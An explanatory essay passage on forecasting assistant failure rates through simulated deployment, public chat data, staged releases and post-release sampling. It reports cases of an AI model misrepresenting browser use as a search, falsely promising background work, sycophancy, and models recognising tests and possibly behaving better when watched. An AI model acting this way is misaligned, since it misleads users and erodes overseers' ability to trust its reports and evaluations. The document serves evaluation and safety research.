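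OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a failure that occurred ten times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would have been about 7 or 15. The method was most useful when a failure's frequency changed substantially between models. It predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 such cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, it was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories than assuming no change.

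The method can reveal a failure that no existing test covers. GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. When the researchers later simulated that model's release, their automated search found the behaviour, so they could have caught it before the real release. But the method underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would do the same thing. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real service.

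Models also recognise most prepared tests, and may behave better because of it. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the conversations in each set of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

A random sample also lets a developer estimate how often failures happen. Anthropic's stress test on relationship advice couldn't do this because it used only conversations where earlier models had failed. But rare failures are still hard to find, and OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily, then correcting the rates with the same kind of weighting that developers use for small groups.

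A large sample also doesn't automatically reveal who is affected. In 300,000 conversations, the group from the opening example would account for 6,000 conversations and about 300 failures, but the overall failure rate would still be only 0.1%. The developer has to know which conversations came from that group to notice the pattern. The text shows which language a user writes in, but often not their age or background, and removing identifying details to protect privacy can make these harder to infer.

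### People who don't use the product yet

Weighting can't add a group that has no conversations in the records. Past conversations also can't show what people will ask once a new feature attracts them, or why others tried the assistant once and left. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used 100,000 older, public conversations from WildChat to predict failure rates in ChatGPT. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations. That makes public data useful to a developer with no users. But the errors were much larger for failures connected with tools and long tasks, such as falsely promising to keep working in the background. WildChat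 contains few conversations of that kind.

Employees are an even narrower substitute for diverse users. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks and found about half as many serious problems as with the previous model. OpenAI treats this mainly as evidence about risks inside the company, because outside customers use the model differently.

To learn about missing groups, the developer has to recruit people from them and let them bring their own requests. Online panels only partly solve this problem. HUMAINE could give people over 55 the correct weight in its results, but those who take paid studies on Prolific may be more comfortable with computers than others their age. To reach people who are rarely online, the developer may need to work with local organisations or run field studies, in which researchers watch people use the assistant at home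 or at work. NIST, the US standards agency, lists field studies as one way to monitor AI systems after release.

### Releasing in stages and sampling afterwards

Staged release limits the harm from failures that earlier tests missed, but only if the early stages include the people affected. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users due to follow within days. Releasing in this order may reveal little about teenagers or users of the free version.

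Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and gives a new model to a random 1% of its users. On the first day, the group from the opening example would hold about 200 conversations with the new model, and about ten would go wrong. Those ten failures would barely affect an average over 10,000 conversations, so the developer needs to grade a separate sample from each group. Approval ratings are not enough to find failures, since users in OpenAI's A/B tests seemed to like the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

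After release, users' reactions can point to problems missing from the developer's list. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then judge whether the assistant had caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to break OpenAI's Model Spec. One involved a user from a group few developers would think to test, people who have just felt an earthquake. The user asked where the centre of the strong earthquake they had just felt was. The assistant described a different earthquake, then repeatedly insisted that there was no evidence of a recent one in the user's area.

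A developer who read only such conversations would still miss most failures. If the user's mood worsens in a tenth of conversations, and the assistant breaks the rules twice as often in those as in the rest, they make up only 18% of the conversations with violations. The other 82% include conversations where the user is pleased with a flattering answer or doesn't notice a wrong dose. The developer should therefore also grade a random sample, with extra conversations from small groups. When several failures seem to share a language, a subject or a way of objecting, checking 60 new conversations of that kind can show whether the pattern is real.
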